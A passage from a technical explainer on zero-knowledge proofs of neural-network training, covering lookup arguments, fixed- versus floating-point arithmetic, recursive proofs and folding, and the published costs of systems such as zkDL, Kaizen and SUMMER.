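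- each bit b is 0 or 1, which is the equation b × (b − 1) = 0;
- the bits, multiplied by their place values, add up to the number;
- the output is (1 − sign bit) × the number.

The output is 83 in the first case and 0 in the second. zkDL splits the number into bits before rescaling it, so the lowest bits are the remainder and the prover can use the same bits to prove the rescaling. This requires committing to dozens of bits for every ReLU.

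Smoother functions, such as exponentials and the ReLU-like functions GELU and SiLU, would take many constraints to compute from scratch. Most systems use a lookup argument instead. The prover and verifier agree on a table of all valid input–output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. *Sable* uses a method called LogUp, which first combines each pair into a single number with a random multiplier. Suppose that the table holds 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover used 3, 1 and 3. It commits to these values and to the number of times it used each table entry. The verifier then picks a random x, and the prover shows that

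1/(x − 3) + 1/(x − 1) + 1/(x − 3) = 1/(x − 1) + 2/(x − 3)

If the prover had used 7, the left side would contain 1/(x − 7), which no term on the right could match, and the two sides would differ for almost every x. But a cheater could escape detection by using the false value 7 exactly p times in a field with p elements, because the terms would add up to p/(x − 7), which is zero in that field. This is possible with large models, since running 16,384 tokens (word fragments) through a 32-billion-weight model takes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times *Sable*'s prime. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups smaller than p and keeps a separate count for each.

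A lookup argument can also do range checks by looking values up in a table of the permitted ones (*Certified but Private*, 2026). A table with a row for every 16-bit input has 65,536 rows, which is too many for some provers. *NanoZK* (2026) stores fewer points and interpolates between them, which adds one multiplication and one addition to each lookup.

Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, uses several of these techniques. The prover looks up the exponential of each score, adds them up and divides each one by the total. The division is another quotient-and-remainder equation, but the divisor is now secret, and the remainder must be smaller than the divisor. Normalisation layers, which keep activations at a standard size, need a reciprocal square root, which the prover can look up.

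### The backward pass and the optimiser

In the one-weight network from the first section, the gradient was the error in the output multiplied by the input. A layer with many weights follows the same rule with matrices. If the forward pass computes Z = A × W from the inputs A and the weights W, and G is the gradient for Z, then:

- the gradient for the weights is Aᵀ × G;
- the gradient for the inputs, which the previous layer needs, is G × Wᵀ.

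The raised T stands for the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Sumcheck handles these products like any others, and the prover does not need a new commitment for Wᵀ because swapping rows and columns only swaps the variables in the multilinear extension. For example, if a matrix has the extension 1 + 2x + y, its transpose has the extension 1 + x + 2y. Each forward product leads to two backward products, so a training step involves about three times as much matrix multiplication as the forward pass alone.

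The backward pass also needs the derivative of every non-linear function. The derivative of ReLU is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so the prover multiplies the gradient by (1 − sign bit). zkDL reuses the sign bit from the forward pass, which prevents a trainer from treating a number as positive in one pass and negative in the other. GELU's derivative has its own lookup table. Gradients are products too, so the prover has to rescale them and prove their ranges.

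The optimiser updates the weights at the end of the step. The one in the one-weight example only multiplies and subtracts, so it is easy to prove. Adam, a common choice for language models, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the gradient's square, and changes the weight in proportion to m/√v. Each weight therefore needs a square root and a division at every step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) approximates 1/√v with a table of values and linear interpolation between them.

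Fixed-point numbers work poorly for Adam because v, its running average of squared gradients, can be tiny. At zkDL's scale of 65,536, a gradient of 0.001 becomes 66. Its square is 4,356, which rescales to 0.07 and rounds to zero, so the gradient adds nothing to v. A weight update of 0.000005 also rounds to zero because it is a third of the smallest step this scale can represent. A prover can use a finer scale for v and the weights, but the integers get larger and need wider range checks.

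### Seeds and batch order

Training uses random numbers to shuffle the data and sometimes to switch off parts of the network. The algorithm that generates these numbers always gives the same ones from the same seed, so the prover can include it in the proof. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the committed specification contains one seed for shuffling and a master seed for all other random numbers. The proof includes the calculation that selects the examples for step t from the shuffling seed. A Merkle path, the list of hashes linking an item to the root, shows that each example comes from the committed dataset.

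The number of constraints depends heavily on the hash function. A 30-level Merkle path takes an estimated 1,500 constraints with Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs, while a 20-level path takes an estimated 150,000 with SHA-256.

A trainer who could choose the seed might try several and keep the run with the best result. *Sable* deals with a similar problem in inference, where a seed determines which words the model picks. It derives the seed from a number the client supplies, so the server cannot choose it.

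### A proof about a copy

All of this proves that a fixed-point version of the training ran correctly. The GPU ran a floating-point version, and the two give different results. One sum in 32-bit floating point shows the difference:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so near 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8. If a chip adds 1 to 100,000,000, it rounds the result back down to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If it subtracts before adding the 1, the answer is 1. In a finite field the answer is 1 in either order.

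The order of additions therefore matters in floating point, so Freivalds' test can reject honest work. Suppose the GPU multiplies the single row A = (100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000) by a matrix B with the columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). It correctly returns C = (0, 1). With r = (1, 1), the verifier computes Cr = 1. It also computes Br = (1, 1, 1) and then A(Br), which is the sum above and comes to 0. These differ, so the verifier rejects a correct product. If the verifier used exact arithmetic, that would fix this case but not the general problem. For example, if B had a column (1, 1, 1), an honest GPU would return 0 where the exact answer is 1.

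*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) gives two remedies: do the multiplication in a finite field, or accept any difference below a small tolerance. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) takes the second approach, using a version of Freivalds' test with a tolerance set by measuring honest GPU runs. A cheater can make any change that stays within the tolerance. The tolerance must be larger if results are checked after the GPU has rounded them to 16 bits, because the rounding discards 16 binary digits.

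A developer could also close the gap by training in fixed point from the start and releasing those weights, so that the proof covers the real computation. Solberg takes this position on inference, where the server must run the same integer model that the proof covers.

The best evidence on how using whole numbers affects accuracy also comes from inference. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, to whole numbers and compared it with the 16-bit floating-point original. The two agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, and the integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. According to Solberg, FlashProve, a similar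 system from Anthropic, picks a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

In these tests, the developers had already trained the models in floating point. Training in fixed point is probably harder, since errors carry over from step to step and small updates can round to zero. Sun and colleagues trained a network of 10 million weights at a scale of 65,536 and saw no number grow too large for its 32 bits. They reported proving times and proof sizes but not the trained network's accuracy, so their work does not show whether a large model would learn as well in fixed point as in floating point.

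### Proving the floating-point arithmetic itself

The opposite approach is to leave the training unchanged and write constraints for the floating-point standard, IEEE 754. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and significant digits, all of which are whole numbers that a finite field can represent. In 32-bit format, 100,000,000 is 12,500,000 × 8. To prove that adding 1 gives 100,000,000 again, the prover shows that 100,000,001 = 12,500,000 × 8 + 1 and that the remainder is less than half of 8, so rounding down was correct. This closely resembles the fixed-point rescaling, but the divisor now depends on the numbers, so the prover must also show that 8 is the right divisor for a sum of this size. It must align the two exponents before adding and apply the standard's rule for ties.

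Garg, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Succinct Zero Knowledge for Floating Point Computations*, reported a scheme that is about 57 times faster for 32-bit numbers than a scheme that follows the floating-point standard exactly. Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues later built what they describe as the first circuits that fully comply with the standard, to let people prove they are within a certain region without revealing their exact location. Their circuits need 64 constraints for each 32-bit multiplication when the prover handles 32,768 multiplications together.

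Each multiply-add in training multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a 32-bit running sum. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 constraints, with 30 to 50 for the multiplication and 40 to 60 for the addition and rounding. They have not yet measured it, and give a range of 50 to 150. The table compares their estimates with the usual fixed-point methods.

| Operation | Use in training | Fixed-point method | Estimated constraints in floating point |
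|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | Matrix products, forward and backward | One sumcheck for the whole product | 90 |
| GELU, SiLU and their derivatives | Activations | Lookup | 15 |
| Exponential | Softmax, loss | Lookup | 250 |
| Logarithm | Loss | Lookup | 250 |
| Square root | Normalisation, Adam | Lookup | 200 |
| Division | Softmax, normalisation, Adam | Quotient and remainder, or lookup | 200 |

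The multiply-adds account for more than 99% of the total in their design, because there are so many of them and each needs its own constraints. Ordinary sumcheck, which could otherwise cover them all at once, fails on rounded sums for the same reason as Freivalds' test. Multiplying a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix by a 16,384 × 16,384 one, which the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 does several times in each layer, would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints. One GPU would need about 19 months to prove them at the assumed rate of a million constraints per second. They therefore propose to prove only a random sample of the entries, which a later section covers.

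Another option is to convert the floating-point numbers to very long whole numbers and run Freivalds' test on those. But these numbers would not fit in the prover's field, so each operation would take about 121 times as much computation, and the prover would still have to prove every rounding separately.

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares whole-number and floating-point arithmetic, using the circuits of Ernstberger and colleagues. Proving one token's passage through one of the 48 blocks of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights took 95 seconds in whole numbers. The same proof in floating point would take an estimated 34 hours, nearly 1,300 times as long, and use 73 to 139 times as much memory. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving the training of decision trees, uses fixed point to avoid this overhead.

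The constraints must also match the particular chip, because different GPUs add numbers in different orders and treat very small numbers differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) used targeted tests to work out these rules for three generations of NVIDIA chips, then reproduced the chips' matrix products exactly on a CPU. As of June 2026, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody had proved the backward pass of a full language model in its original floating-point arithmetic. They plan to do this for a transformer, the standard type of language model, with only a million weights, and they call it the riskiest step in their plan.

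### Sumcheck with a tolerance

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) changes the protocol so that it accepts rounded numbers. The prover and verifier work with real or complex numbers, and the verifier checks that two values are close instead of equal. In the example from the previous section, an honest prover with the total 4 and no rounding errors sends the polynomial 2X + 1. With rounding errors, the prover might send 2.001X + 0.998. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 sum to 3.997, so a verifier with a tolerance of 0.01 accepts it. The tolerance halves in each round after the first.

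The security proof needs a new argument for real numbers. In a finite field, a cheater's false polynomial almost never agrees with the true one at the verifier's random point, but with real numbers a cheater can shrink the error gradually. Suppose the claimed total is too high by 1. The cheater sends a polynomial that is too high by X, so its error is 0 at X = 0 and 1 at X = 1, and it passes the check. If the verifier draws 0.3, the remaining claim is wrong by only 0.3. After 30 rounds, the error is typically about one ten-trillionth.

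The verifier can still catch the cheater if the tolerance is much smaller than the errors that matter. Bitan and colleagues proved how much smaller it has to be, using bounds on how often a polynomial can be close to zero. In their example, the prover multiplies two lists of about a billion numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The verifier needs a tolerance 2^111 times smaller than the error it wants to catch to reject a false total at least half the time, and 2^227 times smaller to miss fewer than one false total in a billion. The 32-bit numbers in training have only 24 significant binary digits, so both sides would need much more precise arithmetic than training does. Software can build such arithmetic from ordinary floating-point instructions, and Bitan and colleagues expect this to be faster than computing in a large finite field.

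The proof shows only that a result is close to the exact answer, so it accepts honest GPU output but also output that a cheater has altered slightly. Bitan and colleagues point out that if the prover can control the direction of each rounding error, someone has to work out how large the combined error could become. Small errors in one training step affect every later step, so a developer could perhaps steer the final model while staying within the tolerance at every step. The Fiat–Shamir method also offers less protection than usual here, since a cheater can retry each round until it gets a random number that shrinks its error more.

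Bitan and colleagues left three problems open: extending the method to whole circuits, finding polynomial commitments that tolerate rounding, and building a working prover. In November 2026, Das, Gupta and colleagues solved the first problem in theory with an approximate version of GKR (*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*). Their verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within a small distance of the exact answer, and almost always rejects an output beyond a larger distance. Between those distances, it may accept or reject. The method needs precision that grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the circuit.

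They prove theorems about circuits of additions and multiplications but give no timings for a working prover. ReLU's comparison with zero and the lookups for other functions would need separate treatment. Their zero-knowledge version requires communication that grows at least in proportion to the length of the secret input, so if a developer hid its weights, the proof would be at least comparable in size to the model.

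## Joining the proofs of many training steps into one

A training run may have thousands or millions of steps. If the prover proved each one separately, the verifier would receive one proof per step. Sun and colleagues measured a version of zkDL, their system for proving training, that proves everything in sequence. For each step of a network with 10 million weights, the verifier received about 590 kilobytes and spent 45 seconds checking. At that rate, 10,000 steps would require 5.9 gigabytes of data and more than five days of checking.

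An interactive proof needs no proof files, but the verifier must stay online while the prover works. Liang and colleagues list one such system, DPproof, in which the auditor stayed online for about 100 hours while the prover proved the training of a model with 41,000 weights. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, better ways of joining the proofs of many steps are therefore essential for going beyond toy examples.

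### What links one step to the next

Proofs of individual steps must be linked to prove a whole training run, because a developer could otherwise combine valid steps from unrelated runs. The prover publishes a commitment C(t) to the training state after every step t, and the proof of step t refers to both C(t − 1) and C(t). The verifier checks that each step starts from the commitment where the previous one ended. Because commitments are binding, the prover cannot finish one step with one set of weights and start the next with another.

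If the one-weight network from the first section trains on the same example three times, its weight goes from 2 to 1.94, then 1.8908, then 1.8505. The prover publishes a commitment to each of the four weights and a proof of each of the three steps. It cannot insert a step that starts from 1.5, because no commitment in the chain opens to 1.5.

The links have to cover more than the weights. If the committed state left out Adam's running averages, the trainer could reset them whenever that helped. Every proof must also refer to the same dataset root and specification hash, or the trainer could switch datasets halfway through. Each proof also has to include the step number, which determines the batch and often the learning rate. Without it, a trainer could use one favourable batch a hundred times and present each repetition as a new step.

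### Proving that the previous proof was valid

In 2008 Paul Valiant described a way to replace the whole pile with a single proof, which he called incrementally verifiable computation. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can write it as constraints and add them to the constraints for the next training step. The proof of step t, written π(t), then shows that the prover knows a state W(t − 1), a batch, a seed and an earlier proof π(t − 1) such that:

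1. W(t − 1) matches the commitment C(t − 1);
2. the batch is the one that the specification selects from the committed dataset at step t;
3. the update rule turns W(t − 1) into a state that matches C(t);
4. the verifier's program accepts π(t − 1) as a proof for C(t − 1). At t = 1 there is no earlier proof, and C(0) must be the published commitment to the initial weights.

The verifier checks only the last proof. If it accepts π(3) in the one-weight example, the prover must know a correct third step and a valid π(2). A valid π(2) requires a correct second step and a valid π(1), which requires a correct first step from the initial weight.

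This works because the proofs are succinct. Checking the previous proof takes the same number of constraints at every step, so the proof for 10,000 steps is as short and as quick to check as the proof for one. If the time to check a proof were proportional to the computation it covered, the constraints for each step would grow with the number of steps before it.

The prover also doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train. It has a valid proof for the current model at every step, so it can stop at whichever step gives the result it likes best. A verifier who wants to prevent this must check that the specification fixes the number of steps.

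Checking the previous proof can add many constraints. If that proof relies on a Merkle tree and the verifier's program opens 95 random positions in it, the estimates in the previous section give about 140,000 constraints with Poseidon, the hash function designed for proofs, and more than 14 million with SHA-256. In proofs based on elliptic curves, the values being proved belong to one finite field and the coordinates of the curve's points belong to another, so the prover has to imitate one field's arithmetic inside the other. Designers often avoid this by alternating between two curves, chosen so that the coordinates of each curve's points belong to the same field as the values proved with the other.

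Recursion also weakens the security argument. To show that a successful prover must know the earlier proof, cryptographers describe a procedure that extracts that proof from the prover. Each layer of extraction can multiply the running time, so for a chain of thousands of proofs the procedure takes too long for the argument to give a meaningful guarantee. Designers of long chains assume the chains are secure anyway, and nobody knows of a practical attack that exploits their length.

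The Fiat–Shamir method also makes recursion harder. The verifier's program computes the hash that supplies the random numbers, so the prover has to include that computation in its constraints. The defence against the 2025 attack on GKR-type proofs is to use a hash too complex for the circuit to compute, which is hard to combine with recursion. The attack requires the attacker to design the circuit, so a verifier who can inspect the circuit has some protection.

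Joining the proofs in a tree shortens the chain. The prover proves the steps separately, joins the proofs in pairs, then joins the pairs, and so on. For 10,000 steps this takes 14 levels. Many machines can also share the work, since proving one step no longer requires the proof of the step before. The developer would train first, save every intermediate state and then prove the steps in parallel.

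### Folding

Even a short proof takes many constraints to check, so cryptographers have looked for ways to postpone most of the checking to the end of the training run. A folding scheme merges two claims of the same form into one. The prover keeps a single claim throughout the run, folds each new step into it and proves it once, after the last step. Abhiram Kothapalli, Srinath Setty and Ioanna Tzialla introduced the best-known scheme, Nova, in 2021.

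Suppose step 1 contains the multiplication 2 × 3 = 6 and step 2 contains 4 × 5 = 20. The verifier draws a random number r, say 10, and the prover adds 10 times each number in the second equation to the matching number in the first:

- a = 2 + 10 × 4 = 42
- b = 3 + 10 × 5 = 53
- c = 6 + 10 × 20 = 206

But 42 × 53 is 2,226, not 206, because multiplying two sums produces cross terms. Nova therefore uses a looser equation, a × b = u × c + e, which adds the numbers u and e. An ordinary multiplication has u = 1 and e = 0. When the prover folds two ordinary multiplications, it sets u = 1 + r and e = r × T, where T is a correction for the cross terms. Here r = 10 and T = 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 − 6 − 20 = −4, so u = 11 and e = −40. The folded equation holds, since 11 × 206 − 40 = 2,226.

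The prover has to commit to T before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose T to make a false claim pass. Suppose it falsely claims that 4 × 5 = 21. With r = 10, c becomes 216 and u × c is 2,376, so the equation holds only if e = −150, which requires T = −15. A prover that had already committed to −15 would pass, but only because r happened to be 10. Whatever T it commits to, the false claim passes for at most two values of r in the field.

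In a real training step, a, b and c are very long lists, and the verifier sees only commitments to them. Folding uses commitments that anyone can combine without opening them. In the Pedersen scheme, which zkDL also uses, multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two lists. The constraints for each step therefore only have to check that the prover combined the commitments correctly, which takes a few elliptic-curve operations and a hash.

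Folding suits training because every step runs the same operations, so all the claims have the same form. However, it takes a lot of memory. The running claim is not yet a short proof, and the prover needs the folded lists to prove it at the end. These lists are as long as the witness of a full training step, which includes all its activations and gradients.

In an accumulation scheme, the prover still makes a proof for each step, but the constraints for the next step leave out the slowest part of checking it, usually the opening of a polynomial commitment. The prover merges the postponed checks into one, which it completes at the end. *ZKTorch* proves inference this way and accumulates the proofs in parallel instead of one after another. According to Xia and colleagues, the fine-tuning system VFT can fold the proofs of its steps into one certificate for the whole run.

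### The first proof of a complete run

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gave the first formal definition of a proof of training. It treats the learning algorithm as a fixed function of the data and the random numbers, so once these are committed, exactly one model is correct. The proof is sound if the trainer cannot get any other model accepted. The definition assumes that the trainer commits to the data honestly, and the verifier can supply the random numbers if it fears that the trainer would choose them maliciously. The proof must be much shorter than the training computation, but the time to check it may grow in proportion to that computation. This is a weaker requirement than the succinctness defined in the first section.

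Garg and colleagues built a prover for logistic regression, a single-layer model that predicts a yes-or-no answer. Their dataset had 262,144 records of 1,024 numbers each, about 4 gigabytes. Training without a proof takes about a second, or 11.5 seconds with arithmetic in the 128-bit field that the proof needs. The prover took 70 minutes on one processor thread, in a machine with 512 gigabytes of memory. Of that, 518 seconds went to the training and 3,690 seconds to checks on the data, which the trainer can reuse for other models trained on the same data. The verifier took 27 seconds. The proof is under 350 megabytes, including up to an estimated 140 megabytes for a preparatory phase that the team did not implement or time.

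One method lets the prover handle rounding without splitting every number into bits. The prover simulates 512 parties who train the model together, each holding only a scrambled share of the numbers, and commits to a record of what each party saw. The verifier then picks some of the parties at random and checks their records. If the prover cheated, the records will almost certainly be inconsistent. If the prover was honest, the verifier learns nothing about the data or the model, because it sees only a limited number of shares.

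Used alone, this technique produces a proof as long as the computation. Garg and colleagues therefore prove the matrix products with sumcheck and hash-based commitments and open the records only for the other operations. The proof still grows with the number of steps. Each batch of 1,024 records adds about 765 kilobytes, so each pass through the data, which takes 256 batches, adds about 196 megabytes.

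### Merging steps instead of chaining them

zkDL joins steps without recursion. GKR normally starts from a network's output and works back to its input one layer at a time, but ReLU interrupts this chain. At every ReLU, zkDL's prover commits to the bits of the numbers going through it, and these bits fix the inputs and outputs of the neighbouring layers. With the weights and gradients also committed, every matrix product in the run becomes a separate claim about committed numbers, and the prover can prove these claims in any order or all together.

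To merge four matrix products, the verifier draws two random numbers, v and w, and multiplies the four claims by (1 − v)(1 − w), (1 − v)w, v(1 − w) and vw. With v = 5 and w = 3, these multipliers are 8, −12, −10 and 15. The prover then proves the sum of the multiplied claims with a single sumcheck. If the third claim is too high by 1, the sum is too low by 10. The prover committed to the matrices before the verifier drew v and w, so it cannot plan for errors to cancel. Each doubling of the number of products adds one random number and one round of sumcheck. A run of 1,024 steps with eight products per step, all the same size, has 8,192 products and needs only 13 extra rounds.

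Sun and colleagues tested zkDL on a network with eight hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 10 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a squared-error loss and batches of 64. The prover ran on one A100, a data-centre GPU. These are the costs per training step:

| What the prover merged | Proving time | Commitments and proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
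| Nothing | 49 s | 835 kB | 46 s |
| All layers of one step | 6.2 s | 282 kB | 6.3 s |
| 16 steps | 0.84 s | 62 kB | 0.84 s |
| 1,024 steps | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.19 s |

Grouping more than 16 steps makes proving no faster per step, because the GPU runs out of memory and has to move data in and out. Proof size and checking time per step keep falling, but a proof for 1,024 steps is still about 9 megabytes and takes more than three minutes to check. Those training steps involve about four trillion arithmetic operations, which the same GPU could do in seconds. At this scale, the proof protects the developer's privacy but saves the verifier no computation. Sun and colleagues attribute the slow checking to a procedure that runs mostly in sequence and so makes little use of the GPU.

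In theory the prover could merge the whole run into one proof, but it would have to store every intermediate state. At 32 bits per weight, the states of this network take about 43 gigabytes for 1,024 steps and 420 gigabytes for 10,000. The prover therefore handles the steps in groups, and the proof grows with the number of groups. Recursion could join the groups, but the constraints would have to include zkDL's verifier, which is slow.

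### Recursive proofs for neural networks

Abbaszadeh and colleagues built Kaizen, the first section's example of a system with all four desired properties. It proves each step with a GKR-style proof system designed for gradient descent, and each proof also shows that the previous proof is valid. To make recursion more efficient, they developed polynomial commitments that the prover can aggregate and a general method for composing GKR proofs. They report that Kaizen is 24 times faster than generic recursive proofs and needs 27 times less memory. At that speed ratio, a generic recursive prover would need about six hours for a step that takes Kaizen 15 minutes.

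The network was a version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 10 million weights and batches of 16 images. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that it is simplified and smaller than the original VGG-11. The first version of the paper by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, from February 2024, gives 22 minutes per step, a proof of 1.36 megabytes and 103 milliseconds to check it. Some accounts repeat these figures instead of 15 minutes, 1.63 megabytes and 130 milliseconds. The revised version, from July, also measures a tree-based form of recursion.

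At 15 minutes per step, a run of 10,000 steps would take 150,000 minutes, or about 104 days, to prove. Liang and colleagues report 882 seconds for proving a step and list 218 seconds separately for committing to the weights. If the 882 seconds don't include the commitment time, the total is 127 days. With batches of 16, 10,000 steps cover 160,000 images, or about three passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. One hundred passes would take nearly nine years to prove. A developer who joined the proofs in a tree could spread the work over a hundred machines and prove the 10,000 steps in about a day, if joining the proofs added little time, but would still pay for 104 days of machine time.

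Training is harder to prove for recurrent networks, which read a text one character at a time, using the same weights for every character and passing an internal state from each to the next. The backward pass has to go back through all the characters and add up the gradients for the shared weights. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves the whole step, including the weight update, with sumcheck for the matrix products and LogUp lookups for functions such as softmax. It then folds the commitments and proofs of the separate steps together using Merkle trees. For a network with 12 million weights, the prover takes 70.1 seconds per step, so 10,000 steps would take about eight days. The final proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. Li and Fan report that SUMMER is 8.5 times faster than an ordinary recursive prover and uses 11.6 times less memory.

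These are still small networks. The comparisons that Liang and colleagues and Xia and colleagues published in October and November 2026 list no proof of full training for a network larger than SUMMER's. The systems they list for models with billions of weights prove that a model produced a given output, that fine-tuning correctly updated a small add-on to the model, or that the finished model has some property.

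### Why the published figures differ so much

zkDL needs less than a second per step and Kaizen 15 minutes, a factor of about a thousand, for networks with the same number of weights. The table extrapolates the published figures to 10,000 steps. It also includes ZkAudit, the auditing system from the first section, which proves each step of a 3.5-million-weight image network separately in 328 seconds. Liang and colleagues give the size of each of its proofs as 9 kilobytes and the checking time as 6 milliseconds.

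| System | Network | How it joins steps | Proving 10,000 steps | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | Separate proofs | 38 days | 90 MB | 1 minute |
| zkDL | Fully connected, 10 million weights | Merges groups of 1,024 | 2.4 hours | 87 MB | 32 minutes |
| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11, 10 million weights | Recursion | 104 days | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
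| SUMMER | Recurrent, 12 million weights | Folding with Merkle trees | 8 days | 0.165 MB | 0.02 seconds |

Xia and colleagues warn that readers cannot directly compare published performance figures of this kind, because the hardware, security levels, finite fields and number formats differ. The table is therefore not a ranking.

Much of the performance gap between zkDL and Kaizen comes from how they join steps. Merging made zkDL 57 times faster than its sequential version on the same GPU. Kaizen's prover has to include a check of the previous proof in every step, but its verifier takes a fraction of a second, compared with half an hour for zkDL's. A regulator with many runs to check, or members of the public who want to check a model themselves, would care more about the verifier's time than the prover's.

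The two systems also prove different computations. zkDL's network uses each weight once per image, so its forward pass takes about 10 million multiplications per image. Kaizen's VGG-11 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at many positions in the image, and its standard form needs about 150 million multiplications for an image of CIFAR-10's size. Kaizen uses smaller batches, but its training step still contains roughly three to four times as many multiplications as zkDL's. zkDL's squared-error loss is also simpler to prove than the usual loss for image classifiers, which requires softmax and a logarithm.

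Sun and colleagues wrote zkDL for GPUs, and merging speeds up the prover mainly because a GPU can work on many stacked matrices at once. They acknowledge that, in theory, merging doesn't change the amount of proving work. On a processor with few parallel units, merging would shorten the proof but would speed up the prover much less.

The two systems also differ in security. zkDL's elliptic curve provides about 128 bits, meaning that the best known attack takes around 2^128 operations, while the settings Garg and colleagues use provide 115 bits. Designers can make a prover faster by accepting a lower level of security. zkDL's commitments are vulnerable to quantum computers, while Garg and colleagues' hash-based commitments probably are not. zkDL's protocol is interactive as described, and its security theorems assume that the verifier follows the protocol. To give the proof to a third party,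 the developer would have to add the Fiat–Shamir method.

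## Why proving takes longer than computing

Sumcheck adds very little computation to a matrix product, but proving a whole training step takes thousands of times longer than running it. Xia and colleagues measured this in November 2026 for a language model with 7 billion weights. On the same GPU, the proof took 5,000 times as long as the step for a 64-token input and 11,000 times as long for a 2,048-token input. The step used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Full training would be even harder to prove.

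Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proofs of this kind take longer than the computation itself. The prover computes in a finite field on chips built for low-precision numbers. The witness is far larger than the model, the prover has to commit to nearly all of it, and the data may not fit in the GPU's memory.

### Wide numbers on chips built for narrow ones

AI chips multiply matrices of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in special units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. Proof systems based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits. A GPU stores each of these as eight 32-bit pieces and multiplies them much as people multiply on paper. Multiplying 47 by 36 this way takes four small multiplications, one for each pair of digits, plus some carrying. Multiplying two numbers of eight pieces each takes 64 small multiplications (Narang, Daftardar and Reagen, 2026, *zkDuel*). The GPU then reduces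 the result to a number below the field's prime, which takes roughly as many multiplications again.

Proving runs on the GPU's ordinary 32-bit integer units. *ZKProphet* (Verma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several generations of NVIDIA chips and found that the integer speed of each processor block had stayed the same. Newer GPUs prove faster mainly because they have more blocks. Until very recently, provers did not use the tensor cores.

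The mismatch is worse on TPUs, Google's AI chips. *Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof* (Tong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual way of multiplying long integers uses less than 1% of a TPU's computing capacity. The carries must be computed one after another, and a TPU is slow at moving individual numbers because it handles data in large blocks.

### A witness larger than the model

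The witness for a training step includes every activation and gradient, every value the prover looks up in a table, and the number of times it uses each table entry. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the LoRA prover that Xia and colleagues tested, now called VeriLoRA, and reported its memory use in *zkLoRA*. To prove one training step of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2 on a single example, the prover allocated 2,933 gigabytes of GPU memory in total, although the model's weights take up only 14 gigabytes in 16-bit format. The total includes working space, so the witness is smaller. The prover never needed more than 80 gigabytes at once because it worked through the network one layer at a time and reused the memory.

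Some of the growth comes from the wider numbers, since a 256-bit field element is 16 times as large as a 16-bit value. Non-linear functions add much more. In attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, the network computes a score for every pair of tokens and applies softmax to the scores. The scores cover too wide a range for one lookup table, so VeriLoRA splits each score into five pieces and looks each piece up in a table with 65,536 rows. zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), a prover for language models' answers, does the same. With 2,048 tokens, one layer of this LLaMA 2 model has about 134 million scores, which require about 670 million lookups. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples both figures.

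The lookup argument then adds to the witness, because the prover also commits to a fraction that represents each value it looks up, such as 1/(x − 3) for the value 3.

### Committing to every value

Most of the prover's time goes into a few basic operations, which specialists call kernels. The main ones are:

- Multi-scalar multiplication (MSM) multiplies each number in a long list by its own point on an elliptic curve and adds up the results, which gives a commitment to the list.
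- The number-theoretic transform (NTT), the finite-field version of the fast Fourier transform, converts a polynomial between its coefficients and its values at many points.
- Hashing builds the Merkle trees for hash-based commitments, usually after an encoding step that spreads each number over many positions so that a false entry is easy to find.
- A sumcheck pass goes through all the remaining terms of a sum, adds them up to get the prover's next polynomial, and then halves the table of terms.

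Shortcuts can speed up these operations. In an MSM, for example, the prover can group the points that share a multiplier, so that 3P + 5Q + 3R becomes 3(P + R) + 5Q. But the prover still has to process every number at least once. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that takes 463 seconds on a fast server processor to commit to and prove a single polynomial with 268 million coefficients, or about 1.1 gigabytes.

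In Liao and colleagues' tests, committing took longer than the rest of the proof. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, the prover spent 156 to 554 seconds on the commitments and 122 to 249 seconds on everything else.

### Running out of memory

The prover commits to the witness early and needs it again when it opens the commitments, so the data must either stay in the GPU's memory or move to the host computer and back. Xia and colleagues found that moving data took at most 8% of proving time in the systems where they could measure it. Memory capacity was the bigger problem, because a proof that doesn't fit fails. Proving a LoRA step on 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights needed at least 45 gigabytes, so it could not run on a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

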